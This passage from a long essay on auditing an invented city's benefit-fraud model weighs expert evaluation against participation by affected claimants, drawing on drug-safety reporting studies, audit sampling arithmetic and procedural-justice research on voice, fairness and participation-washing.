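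Some evidence suggests that lay people overlook faults that begin before a system produces its output. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on reported incidents. Participants widely recognised failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began earlier, for instance in how the developer collected data. The participants were members of the general public rather than people harmed by a system, but a benefit claimant can't see the training data any better than they could.

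Experts can also apply the same standard everywhere. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that trained outsiders examine both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. These assessors interview people in each role from a fixed list of questions, rate the system against a rubric and write a standard report. If a hundred cities did this, a minister could compare their fraud models, which would be impossible if each city's panel devised its own tests. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six practitioners to assess the method. They call the results early but positive, though they did not compare the method with a participatory audit.

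Their interviews cover the communities a system affects, so the best argument for leaving evaluation to experts may be that auditors could learn what claimants know by asking them, then do everything else themselves. Ten good interviews with minority claimants might well turn up question 14 without a panel, a lottery or fixed terms. If the auditors did poor work, the city could replace them.

Having experts interview affected people fails if the experts choose the wrong people or ignore what they hear. De Canson (2025), in *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science*, thinks the second problem is common. De Canson studied patients with HIV/AIDS, long COVID and a related chronic illness who criticised the research on their own diseases, including who could join a trial and what the trial measured. De Canson accepts that living with a disease doesn't reveal its biology.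 But researchers need background assumptions to draw conclusions from data, and patients can notice when one of these contradicts their daily lives. According to de Canson, researchers largely ignored the criticism, so patients had to find ways to interfere. De Canson chose cases in which the patients' criticism had merit, so we can't use them to estimate how often such criticism is mistaken.

Expert evaluation can also rest on limited evidence. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* cites a review of 903 AI medical devices on the US regulator's list. Only 505 had a reported study of clinical performance. Of those studies, 41 followed patients forward in time and 12 assigned patients to groups at random. Companies may have done other studies, but doctors and patients can't rely on results that weren't published.

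### Officials who oversee algorithms

Expert-only monitoring usually also relies on a caseworker or nurse who can override each output. Ben Green reviewed the research on this role in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that, contrary to policymakers' hopes, the vast majority of it shows that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Green thinks rules that require this oversight can do harm, because they give officials a false sense of security about adopting a system and make suppliers and policymakers less accountable when it fails.

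*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a later experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read about mental health emergencies and chose whether to call for medical help or the police. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often if the person in crisis was a Black or Muslim man. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, its bias did not carry over to their decisions.

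The problem occurred both with and without clinical training, so the city would gain little by replacing caseworkers with claimants. Similarly, lay auditors in Glasgow accepted a planted biography as a genuine search result. But overseers sometimes improve decisions, as in Allegheny County, where screeners more than halved the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. Nobody can tell in advance whether overseers in a given office will fail or help, so the city has to measure the decisions that its staff and model reach together. It should also run a separate test of how it presents scores to caseworkers.

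### Knowing where to look

Those decisions are hard to measure because investigators recorded some honest mistakes as fraud. An analyst who trusts the database will miss these errors, so someone has to read the files.

Suppose the auditors draw 500 files at random from the 100,000 claimants. They can expect to find about 10 wrongful investigations, enough for a rough estimate of the citywide rate. But only about 20 of the files belong to the language minority. At a 4% error rate, the expected number of errors among those 20 is 0.8, and there is a 44% chance that the auditors find none. That chance would be 67% if the minority's rate were only 2%, so finding none would give the auditors almost no information about the group's error rate.

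| Audit | Minority files | Errors expected at the true rate of 4% | Errors expected at the citywide rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 files at random | 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 500 files, split equally among ten language groups | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 25,000 files at random | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000 files from the minority | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |

An audit of 1,000 minority files can test whether the minority's error rate is above 2%. The auditors could decide beforehand to conclude that it is if they find 32 or more errors. They would find that many in fewer than one in a hundred audits if the true rate were 2%, and in about nine in ten if it were 4%. A purely random sample would need 25,000 files to include 1,000 from the minority.

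None of this requires claimants to read files, and a statistician will do the calculations better than they would. But it is hard to know to check this group, because the model might equally be failing deaf people, lodgers, people who have just moved or fathers who live alone. Checking 1,000 files for each of fifty plausible groups would mean reading 50,000 files, enough to cover half of everyone on benefits. Reports can narrow the search. Sixteen reports a year from the minority are far too few for the over-representation test, but if 12 of them mention the same question, that is a good reason to read that group's files first.

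If the city chose audits only from reports, it would never audit a group that doesn't report. It could reserve every third audit for a group that reports unusually little for its size. The auditors would also need some record of people's language, because without it they can't tell which files belong to the minority and can't draw the sample.

The argument is weaker if the city's records are good. With reliable outcome labels and complete data on personal traits, software could compare all fifty groups overnight. Some groups would still stand out by chance, but auditors could check those few by hand and wouldn't need tips from claimants to find them. The software could still only compare groups defined by traits that someone had thought to record.

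### What patients add to drug safety

The best data on what affected people add to professional monitoring comes from medicine, because regulators have collected reports from both groups for years. In Britain, health professionals have reported suspected side effects through the Yellow Card Scheme since 1964, and patients have been able to do so since October 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared the 5,180 patient reports and 20,949 professional reports from the first two years of patient reporting.

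Only 4,340 of the roughly 41,000 different drug-reaction pairings in the reports, or 11%, came from both patients and professionals. Patients typically described a reaction in 45 words and professionals in 15. In a sample that the researchers read closely, 47% of patients' reports explained how the reaction had affected the person's life, compared with 12% of professionals' reports. About 58% of the reports from each group included a reaction that the regulator classes as serious, but professionals more often reported cases that led to a hospital stay (19% compared with 13%) or a death (2.6% compared with 0.7%).

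Avery and colleagues then looked for statistical signals, meaning pairings of a drug and a reaction that appear more often than expected from reports about other drugs. Professionals' reports produced 1,939 signals and patients' reports produced 649. Pooling the two sets produced 508 signals that neither set had produced alone, 47 of which involved serious reactions missing from the official product information. But pooling also made 186 of the professionals' signals disappear, including eight that involved such reactions, because the added reports changed the proportions. The invented city should therefore analyse reports from claimants and caseworkers separately as well as together.

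Avery and colleagues didn't track what the regulator did about any of these signals, but they put a study of this first on their list of further research. The comparison also doesn't prove that the new signals appeared because the reports came from patients. Another 5,180 reports from doctors might have produced new signals too.

Later work supports the finding that patients contribute something different, but not that they are quicker. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a review in which between 11% and 35% of the reactions patients reported were absent from professionals' voluntary reports. *Does patient reporting lead to earlier detection of drug safety signals?* (2018) examines 2,822 reports in the World Health Organization's database, all about reactions that later became recognised safety signals. Patients sent 52.7% of these reports, but their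 share for the median signal was only 25%, so a few signals must account for a large number of patients' reports. Professionals' reports came a median of 7.0 years after the first report of the reaction, and patients' reports came a median of 8.3 years after it. This may be partly because countries such as Britain began accepting reports from patients decades after they accepted them from doctors. But patients were also slower in the Yellow Card data, taking a median of 104 days to report a reaction compared with 28 for professionals, although the figure is missing for more than 60% of patients' reports.

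Menstrual changes after Covid-19 vaccination are an example of a harm that the designers of official forms had not anticipated. The US reporting system did not actively collect information about periods. More than 11,000 people had still used it to report menstrual problems by April 2022, according to *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women’s Health Study*, and the British regulator had received over 50,000 such reports. *Implementation and Results of Active Vaccine Safety Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic* dates the first sign of the problem in Britain's Yellow Card data to January 2021. In October 2022 the European regulator's safety committee decided to add heavy menstrual bleeding to the product information for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

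The reports did not reliably show how large the problem was. *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* (Smaardijk, Jajou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 61 studies, all of which found an increase in at least one menstrual disorder in the first cycle after vaccination. The changes were mostly mild and brief, and a study of nearly 20,000 people put the average delay at less than a day. Yet 52 of the 61 studies relied on questionnaires that people filled in themselves, often after seeing them on social media. *COVID-19 and abnormal uterine bleeding* compares bleeding that people remembered with bleeding recorded at the time. In an online survey of 39,129 vaccinated people, 42% of those with regular cycles remembered bleeding more heavily than usual. In a second group, 9,555 people recorded their cycles in an app, and the vaccinated had no more days of heavy bleeding than the unvaccinated.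 About a third of the unvaccinated also noted heavier bleeding, which is why a study needs a comparison group.

Professional records, by contrast, can miss problems that people don't take to a professional. *Association between SARS-CoV-2 vaccination and healthcare contacts for menstrual disturbance and bleeding* notes that self-reports can capture menstrual changes that bother women but don't send them to a doctor, though media attention can also prompt people to report. A register of clinic visits misses these changes, and media attention still affects it, since news stories also send people to clinics.

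Most harm from medicines is never reported to the regulator by anyone. One estimate, in *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, is that the British scheme receives reports of about 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of others. When Avery and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults, only 8.5% had heard of the scheme. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* (Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies from 25 countries and found recurring obstacles, including not knowing that a reporting scheme exists, complicated forms and no response after a report. People who report can also differ from patients in general. In one French study of patient reporting, about four in five of the 67,526 people were women.

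Benefit claimants would probably add less to monitoring than these patients did, because patients know which drug they took but claimants may not know that a system has scored them. Drug regulators also employ people to read patients' reports and have had decades to learn how to do it.

### Five ways lay people can improve the science

The public can do more than find overlooked harms. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) identifies five parts of a quantitative evaluation that lay people can improve. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs HRDAG, the human rights group that helped analyse complaints against the Chicago police.

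Matias and Price begin with *equipoise*, the medical term for honest uncertainty about which treatment is better, which makes a trial worth running. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* explains that they use the word more broadly, to mean that people who disagree, or don't know what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. The US system for allocating donated kidneys came fairly close to this. Stanford HAI reports that, in the view of a researcher named Robinson, public input into the kidney algorithm produced better consensus on a fair process. Legal limits affected a proposed model based on longevity. In the invented city, claimants and the fraud office could agree before the audit that 32 errors in 1,000 files will mean suspending the use of question 14. Neither side could then easily dismiss the result. Amsterdam had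 no such agreement because the Participation Council had walked out before the pilot began.

Public involvement can also improve measurement. HRDAG warns that developers of medical AI may use spending as a stand-in for health because it is easy to track, even though spending also falls when sick people stop going to the doctor. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used US algorithm had this flaw, because it selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

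That case is weaker support for participation than it first appears, because academics with access to the records discovered the fault, not patients. It shows, however, that a model can predict its target accurately and still fail people because the target is wrong. Someone who had skipped appointments to save money could easily have explained the problem if anyone had told them what the algorithm predicted. Chicago is the better example of lay people correcting a measure, since volunteers there recognised sexual assaults that were labelled improper searches in police summaries.

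*Explanation* means finding out why a system behaves as it does. Matias and Price draw on an experiment that Matias ran with a news community on Reddit. Its moderators wanted readers to fact-check articles from unreliable sources, but nobody knew whether the extra activity would make Reddit's software promote those articles further. The experiment added messages encouraging fact-checking to randomly chosen discussions. In those discussions, readers fact-checked more, and the software then ranked the articles lower. A test of the software alone could not have predicted this, because the result depended on how readers behaved and how the software responded to them.

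*Inference* is the step from a pattern in the data to a conclusion about people. HRDAG gives the example of its project with the American Civil Liberties Union on Allegheny County's screening tool, and says the project found that the tool unfairly labelled certain families "high risk". HRDAG's summary doesn't identify which correction came from the public, so the case is hard to judge as evidence. The invented city's model makes a clearer error when it infers from a "yes" to question 14 that a claimant shares their home. Anyone who reads the minority's language could explain why that doesn't follow.

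The last of the five is *interpretation*. Matias and Price favour discussing results with the community before publishing them, because members may know of something that changed during the study. Suppose wrongful investigations of minority claimants fall from 160 to 100 in a year, and the supplier credits its new model. Claimants might know that an advice centre had started helping people fill in the forms, or that frightened neighbours had stopped claiming. Either would reduce wrongful investigations without any improvement in the model, and the second would be a new harm.

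### Objections to lay evidence

Price writes in HRDAG's newsletter that many scientists and developers think involving communities is probably right but fear it will make the science worse. Matias and Price answer four such worries, drawing largely on the record of participatory science in other fields.

One objection to broad participation is that lay people are subjective. But experts also make judgements that more data can't settle, such as choosing to measure spending instead of illness. This answers the objection well when the task is to decide what matters, but less well when it is to establish a fact. Claimants who are angry with the city may judge every investigation wrongful, so the audit still needs judges who don't know which group a file comes from.

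Another worry is that knowledge from one community won't hold elsewhere. Matias and Price stress that AI systems adapt to several layers of social context, which shape what the systems do, so a laboratory result may not hold elsewhere either. That makes the two kinds of evidence more equal, but it doesn't make local findings general. The discovery about question 14 doesn't help a city with a correct translation, but other cities can copy the method of comparing answers on translated forms.

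Matias and Price think volunteers can produce reliable data if they find real meaning in the work. Motivation helps, but evaluators should still check the data. They could have two people judge each file independently and publish how often the two disagree. They should check expert judges' work the same way.

How much time participation takes is the hardest of the four questions to answer in general. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* describes a three-year effort to work with the community to revise the tool that sets priorities for housing homeless people in Los Angeles. Stanford's patient panel did not delay the hospital's assessments, according to Mello, but it only involved asking four patients about a finished proposal, which takes less time than rebuilding a tool with a community.

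Matias and Price write that participatory evaluations "may not resolve disputes entirely" but can give the two sides better evidence for negotiation.

### Speed, money, secrecy and independence

An engineer with the logs can tell within minutes that a server has failed or that a model has started to score every claim as fraud. A panel that meets quarterly is too slow to help with such problems. Experts lose this advantage when the harm does not appear in the logs. If someone misread question 14, for example, the city's software would record the answer as valid, and such errors could continue for years.

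An expert audit isn't always cheaper than a panel. The invented panel's 30 members and statistician would cost 30,000 euros a year before interpreters and staff, while Amsterdam paid Deloitte 35,000 euros for its work on Smart Check. But the panel would be an added cost, because it doesn't replace the auditors who read 1,000 files. That cost is hard to justify unless the panel directs the auditors to the right files instead of only repeating what they already suspected.

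Experts are usually better suited to tests that must stay secret. A few specialists should test privately for ways to cheat the model and for security holes that would expose claimants' files, and the panel can hear about any they find once the supplier has fixed them. The need for secrecy is a reason to delay telling the panel about these flaws, but the city shouldn't use it to withhold error rates, which wouldn't help anyone cheat.

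The two approaches are more evenly matched on independence. Kim and colleagues note that internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, while outside ones may lack access to the data. An outside firm that hopes to be hired again also has some reason to be lenient. Claimants have an interest in getting paid, and organisations that speak for them may take money from a supplier. Matias and Price, quoted in Inkstain's *Quoting Nathan Mathias and Megan Price* (2025), report that scholars of consumer and environmental protection see transparency as a race between parties that advance knowledge and parties that obstruct it, with each adapting to the other. If that is right, the city would do better to have the panel choose the auditor and the council pay, so that the auditor doesn't depend on the benefits office, than to look for one perfectly neutral evaluator.

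### Dividing the work

The table assigns the main tasks for the invented city. Each judgement depends on facts that could turn out differently.

| Task | Who should do it | What would reverse this |
|---|---|---|
| Testing security, outages and faulty code | Experts alone | Users repeatedly notice serious failures before the experts do |
| Calculating error rates for groups already chosen | Experts alone | Claimants reread a sample of files and show that many of the labels are wrong |
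| Noticing harms that the records don't contain | Affected people | Experts' interviews and random audits find the same harms just as early |
| Saying how much a harm matters to those who suffer it | Affected people | Claimants prefer to leave this to a representative they trust |
| Choosing which groups and outcomes to measure | Both | Complete, reliable records let software compare every plausible group |
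| Finding the cause and checking the repair | Both | Repairs that experts approve alone work equally well for claimants |

The case for relying on experts alone is strongest in the first two rows, where a right answer exists and training helps people reach it. The evidence for the third row comes mainly from the drug safety studies, which are large but concern people who knew what they had taken. The evidence for the last two rows is mostly individual cases, including the Māori speech model, where specialists in the language noticed the fault and engineers traced it.

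Nobody seems to have run both kinds of evaluation on the same deployed system for long enough to compare them. The invented city could start by listing every confirmed fault, with the date, the number of people harmed and who raised it first. Suppose that after three years claimants were the first to raise only two of the 20 faults listed. If those two had harmed 30 people in total and the other 18 had harmed thousands, the city could reasonably shrink the panel and spend the money on auditors. It should keep the panel if one of the two was question 14, which led to about 96 wrongful investigations a year.

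## What makes participation procedurally fair

The invented city could use a list of who found each fault to see which evaluators are more useful, but not to judge whether it had treated claimants fairly along the way. *Procedural fairness* is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, not of the result. Psychologists usually call it procedural justice and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in courts and workplaces.

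### Control over the process and over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this research with simulated legal disputes. They distinguished *process control*, influence over the evidence and arguments that a decision-maker hears, from *decision control*, influence over the result. Later researchers called process control *voice*, the chance to state one's case or view before a decision. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) uses the distinction to compare four ways of settling a dispute. The table's last column adds a rough equivalent in the city.

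| Procedure | Who controls the evidence | Who controls the result | In the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The two sides | The two sides | The panel and the benefits office negotiate a new letter |
| Mediation | The two sides and a mediator | The two sides | An ombudsman helps them to agree |
| Adversarial hearing | The two sides | A third party | Each side argues its case before the council, which decides |
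| Inquisitorial hearing | A third party | A third party | An auditor gathers the evidence and decides |

Thibaut and Walker described adversarial hearings and other procedures to American students without using words like "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority thought the adversarial hearing was the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries whose own courts are inquisitorial, but people in Asian countries tended to be split between adversarial hearings and mediation. Many people would apparently let someone else decide as long as they could present their own case. Thibaut and Walker thought people had a practical reason for this, since influence over the evidence gives them some indirect influence over the result.

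Adversarial hearings gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the facts than a neutral investigation did, so Thibaut and Walker recommended neutral investigation for disputes about the truth and adversarial hearings for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly, but the distinction is useful for the city. An independent translator can settle whether the translation of question 14 misleads people, because that is mostly a factual matter. Deciding how many wrongful investigations are acceptable for each fraud caught involves a conflict of interest, so claimants should be able to argue their side themselves.

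### Voice as a sign of standing

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler thought the practical explanation was incomplete. Under their 1988 *group-value model*, people also treat a procedure as evidence of their standing in a group, and this affects their sense of self-worth. Lind and Tyler expected this social motive to operate alongside the practical one. Bobocel and Gosse write in *Procedural Justice* that Tyler later identified three things people look for: a neutral procedure, an authority with good intentions, and polite treatment that respects their rights.

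Events in New Jersey in the 1980s fit this view. The state required people with car accident claims of up to $15,000 to attend an informal arbitration hearing. It hoped this would reduce its court backlog, but cases took longer. Few of them would have gone to trial anyway, but MacCoun reports that the share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, people on both sides rated telling their story as more important than winning or saving money.

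Lind, Kanfer and Earley tried to separate the two motives in a 1990 experiment with 179 students, who each had to meet a target in a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than students who had no say did. Speaking afterwards couldn't change the target, so those students must have valued something other than influence about being asked. The higher ratings for speaking beforehand suggest that influence mattered too.

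An invitation to speak may be enough to make a procedure seem fairer. *Action or opportunity* describes an experiment with 100 students in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they found the procedure, but actually speaking did not. If claimants respond as the students did, they may value being invited to a public meeting even when few of them attend, and a city could seem fairer for holding a meeting at which it learned nothing.

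Voice can also backfire. In a 1977 experiment on how people share out rewards, Robert Folger found that, under some conditions, giving participants a say made them less satisfied with what they received. Folger and colleagues later called this the *frustration effect*. They also found that other people's opinions of an allocation influence how fair it seems. Panel members hear one another's opinions at every meeting, so a city that ignores its panel may cause more resentment than one that never set up a panel. These short, low-stakes experiments can't show how strong the effect would be among people who have lost a month's benefits.

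A fair procedure usually matters most to people who get a bad result. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) found this pattern across 45 studies. The city therefore has the most to gain from treating people well during an investigation, when it may be tempted to treat them as suspects.

### Explanation and control in algorithmic decisions

Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested some of these ideas with an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. They explained the algorithm's fairness rules to participants, explained how it had reached its result, and then let the group change the division together. Explaining the rules did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Explaining the result had mixed effects and sometimes made the division seem less fair. Perceived fairness consistently improved when the group could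 change the division.

The mixed effects don't justify withholding explanations. If the city tells a claimant that the answer to question 14 raised their score, the claimant may rightly think the system less fair. Control over the outcome was the experiment's most successful feature, but it is also the hardest to copy, because claimants can't simply agree on their own fraud scores the way a group can agree on how to divide goods.

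Giving one group control can also harm another. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports discussions about Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers they choose. Participants debated whether Kiva should decide the order in which loans appear or let lenders sort them as they liked, a choice the study calls "Playing God" versus "Playing the Market". One participant compared the problem to a street market whose vendors take turns at the best stalls. Free sorting gives lenders control, but borrowers whom few lenders favour may never reach the top of the list. In the city, letting caseworkers filter claims however they liked might make the software seem fairer to them but more arbitrary to claimants.

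### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Most of this research measures whether people feel that a procedure is fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld state that they study perceptions of justice, not any objective definition of it. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, in *Procedure*, argue that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them. Considering these perceptions is a sensible minimum, since officials are poor judges of how it feels to receive their letters. But people can feel that they had a fair hearing even when they had no influence.

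MacCoun describes a case where lawyers for both sides agreed on a settlement without their clients present. One lawyer worried that the client, who wanted a day in court, would reject it. The judge put on a robe, called the client into an empty courtroom, and listened as the client testified from the witness chair. The client then accepted the settlement. The hearing may have comforted the client, but it did not change the sum the lawyers had agreed on.

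Cases like this have led some scholars to worry that authorities use respectful procedures as an easy way to make people accept unfair results. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with clients more formal, so that fewer clients would contest the company's decisions. MacCoun doesn't conclude that people are foolish to care about respect. Researchers can compare what people believe about a procedure with how it actually produces results to find out whether people are being misled.

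A procedure that seems fair can discourage people from reporting a fault. Bobocel and Gosse review experiments in which people who got a bad result from a fair procedure thought less of themselves than people who got the same result from an unfair one, probably because they couldn't blame the procedure and so blamed themselves. A claimant who trusts the city's fraud check may decide they filled in the form carelessly and never mention question 14.

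Actual legitimacy depends on what the city does, whatever claimants feel about it. If the city is going to apply a rule to people, it owes them notice of the rule and a chance to be heard by someone who can still change it. It also has to weigh what they say against the other evidence. Claimants could remain furious with a city that did all this, perhaps because they think benefits are too low, or be satisfied with a friendlier city that didn't.

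The results of satisfaction surveys also depend on when the city asks. MacCoun cites research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people choosing a procedure beforehand wanted the one most likely to get them a good result. Afterwards, they judged it by how well they had been treated. If the city surveyed panel members only at the end of their terms, it might learn more about how politely its staff treated them than about how much influence the panel had. It should also ask members at the start what they want to change, and check three years later whether it has changed.

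### Participation-washing

*Participation-washing* is consultation that makes a system appear to have public approval without giving participants any influence over it. Lenhart acknowledges this risk in the proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. Park of the Partnership on AI similarly warns of "ethics-washing" in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI* (2025), where engagement makes a harmful technology look socially beneficial. Participation-washing doesn't require bad intentions. For example, an official may sincerely want to hear from claimants but start asking a month after the council has signed the supplier's contract.

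The dates of consultation are the easiest thing to check. If the city signed the contract in March and first met claimants in April, the claimants can't have influenced the choice of supplier, although they may have influenced the fraud letters. An outsider should also check what the organisers allowed people to discuss. A meeting about the colour and wording of a fraud letter shouldn't count as consultation on fraud scoring, however well the city runs it.

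A more demanding test is for the city's benefits office to write down, before each consultation, what it would do without the panel's advice and give the note to the ombudsman. If the final decision matched the note in all ten consultations over two years, the panel would have had no visible influence. The office might have been right each time, so the ombudsman would need to read its reasons too. The office could also cheat by writing down a worse plan than it intended and then appearing to give way.

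The city could also use MacCoun's idea of comparing beliefs with facts. Suppose 24 of the 30 panel members believe that their advice shaped the last update, but according to its records, the city accepted only one of 20 recommendations and had already planned that change. The city should then correct the members' mistaken belief. The acceptance rate alone would be a poor test because the city could raise it by accepting many trivial suggestions. The city can also act in good faith and still have a low rate if members' recommendations contradicted each other.

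The city's publicity is further evidence of whether the process was fair. The city could accurately say that claimants tested a new letter, but advertising the system as "designed with claimants" would be misleading if those claimants had objected to being scored. Panel members should be able to publish their objections alongside any statement that uses the panel's name.

Consultation can be worthwhile even when participants have little power. Claimants who can change only the text of a letter may prevent people from missing a deadline, and in Amsterdam a council with no veto got the city to remove some variables from its model. Taking part also lets people meet others with the same problem, which may help them organise later. Students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment preferred speaking when it was too late to affect the decision over not speaking at all.

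That last result also supports the critics, since it suggests that people may give an authority credit for listening even when it can no longer change anything. A city can defend limited consultation more easily if it states the limits in the invitation. It might write that the council has decided to keep fraud scoring until 2028 and wants advice only on the form and the letters. People could then decide whether that is worth a day of their time, and those who oppose scoring could campaign elsewhere without seeming to have refused to help.

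### Leventhal's six criteria in the city

In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a more detailed standard, with six criteria he thought people use to judge how an authority allocates things. The list was mostly speculation at the time, but Bobocel and Gosse report that later studies supported it. The table applies the criteria to reports, audits and the panel. For each criterion, it lists a mechanism that would fail to meet it if used alone.

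| Criterion | What it requires | A failure in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules for everyone and over time | Panel: one group of members accepts an update that another would have stopped |
| Bias suppression | No decisions from self-interest or fixed preconceptions | Panel: a member votes on the rule that led to their own investigation |
| Accuracy | Decisions based on good information and informed opinion | Reports: claimants describe what happened but can't see their scores |
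| Correctability | A way to change wrong decisions | Audit: the auditors prove a fault but can't make the city repair it |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of every affected group | Reports: people who fear the city stay silent |
| Ethicality | Agreement with people's moral values | Audit: auditors need language data that some claimants don't want anyone to hold |

Combining the mechanisms solves some of these problems. Auditors can check reports against the records, and the panel can act on an audit by suspending a rule. The panel's own failures need other remedies, such as having every group of members run the same 30 test forms on each update so that they at least start from the same evidence.

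Self-interest is harder to deal with, because every claimant has an interest in how the city treats claimants. A rule that excluded everyone with a stake would leave no affected people on the panel. The city could instead bar a member from a vote only if it would decide that member's own open case, and still let the member describe the case to the others. It should apply the same standard to officials whose bonus or promotion depends on how much fraud they find.

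A panel can also look representative as a whole but work in smaller groups that are not. The 30 members examine monthly updates in groups of five, and five members belong to the language minority. If the city drew the groups by lot, each group would have a 37% chance of including nobody from the minority. If the city instead put one minority member in each of five groups, only the sixth would have none. Each group serves twice a year, so two months would have no minority member reviewing the updates, compared with an average of more than four if groups were drawn by lot. A minority member could agree to be on call for those two months.

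Leventhal expected people to weight the six criteria differently in different situations. Correcting a fault quickly matters more than a perfectly balanced meeting when the fault is stopping payments, but the council has time to hear from every group when it renews the contract for several years. The criteria also conflict, and people who accept all of them can still disagree about whose concerns should count most.

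### More weight for people harmed most

Advocates of equal votes can appeal to Lind and Tyler's idea of standing. A panel member whose vote counts for less than someone else's may reasonably conclude that the city values them less. Equal votes also avoid the need to rank people's suffering. Someone who lost a month's rent was presumably harmed more than someone who got a single phone call from an investigator, but it is harder to compare a late payment with a humiliating home visit.

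Giving every participant an equal vote treats people with very different stakes alike. A claimant whom the system has never harmed loses little if the panel makes a wrong decision, while a minority claimant may lose their income. Park points out that participants' demands often conflict and that organisers may seem forced to prioritise some voices over others. Equal votes don't avoid that choice, because they favour the most common concern.

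The city could give small groups more power over what the panel investigates while keeping equal votes on what it decides. Any three members could order a test, but suspending a rule would take a majority. Nobody would have to prove that they were among those harmed most. To prevent endless requests, each member could support at most four tests a year, which would limit the panel to 40 tests. If each test took one employee a day, the total would be 40 days of work, a modest amount for ensuring that a majority can't refuse to look at a problem it doesn't share.

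This works less well when the facts are already clear and the majority doesn't care. Three members could prove that a rule harms their group and still lose the vote.

### Work by people already harmed

Twelve claimants reported the fault in question 14, 80 supplied their forms, and 30 answered the new question. If each contribution took an hour, claimants spent 122 hours on a mistake in the city's form. A second translator might have noticed it in an afternoon before the city printed the form.

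Some people understandably consider this unfair even if the city pays for their time. Park writes that some forms of participation have exploited the intellectual labour of marginalised communities. A claimant may also have to describe a frightening investigation again to a charity, an auditor and a panel, and payment doesn't make that less distressing.

But leaving people out to protect them would take away their choice. Some want to keep others from going through the same thing, and the New Jersey surveys suggest that telling one's story can matter more than money. Those litigants were speaking about their own cases, though, and might not have enjoyed spending six days a year on other people's.

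It is fairest for the city to do all the work it can before involving claimants. It should analyse its own records, read old appeals and have a second translator check each form before it asks anyone to relive an investigation. When it needs claimants' help, it should ask once and, with their consent, let the charity, the auditors and the panel share the answers. People must be able to stop at any time without giving a reason, and stopping must not affect their benefits.

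### Risks that fall on a minority

Suppose the supplier offers a new version of the fraud model. It would cut wrongful investigations among the majority from 1,840 to 1,440 a year but raise them among the language minority from 160 to 240. The total would fall from 2,000 to 1,680. The panel's 25 majority members vote for it and its five minority members vote against.

The majority has a serious argument, because the new version would spare 320 people a year. Almost any change makes someone worse off, so the city could hardly change anything if every small group had a veto. Rejecting the update would also harm the 400 majority claimants it would have spared, and belonging to a larger group doesn't make them less important.

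But the people voting for the update wouldn't bear the extra risk. A person may accept a danger to themselves in return for a benefit, and a group may too if its members share both the danger and the benefit. Here, one group would get the benefit, while the other, which already faces twice the usual risk, would see its rate rise from 4% to 6%. The vote would be fair in that everyone had an equal say, but the minority could lose every such vote for years. A vote also wouldn't make illegal discrimination legal.

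The minority may not accept the result just because the procedure was polite. MacCoun describes a survey of union members in which those who thought a procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept a supervisor's decision. This was not true of members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. Such people were relatively rare in other research, but a city that repeatedly outvotes a minority might make them more common.

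The panel should ask whether the trade is necessary before accepting it. If all minority claimants use translated forms, the city could score those forms with the old version and the rest with the new one. That would lead to 160 wrongful investigations in the minority and 1,440 in the majority, for a total of 1,600, which is fewer than with either version alone. Running two versions would cost more. It might also look inconsistent, but only because the two groups fill in different forms.

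If no such option exists, a reasonable rule would be that no update may raise a group's rate if that rate is already above average. The city would have to adopt this rule before it knew which groups would benefit, so that nobody would be voting to protect a known advantage. The rule could sometimes block a large gain for many people because of a tiny loss for a few. The council could allow exceptions if it voted on them in public and compensated the people who lost out.

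### Objecting to the purpose

Officials often want participants to discuss a system's errors but not its purpose, and they have some good reasons. In fraud scoring, for example, elected politicians chose to look for fraud, and taxpayers who support that choice have few seats on a panel of claimants. Errors also give engineers something specific to fix, whereas a panel that debated at every monthly meeting whether fraud scoring should exist would have little time to examine updates.

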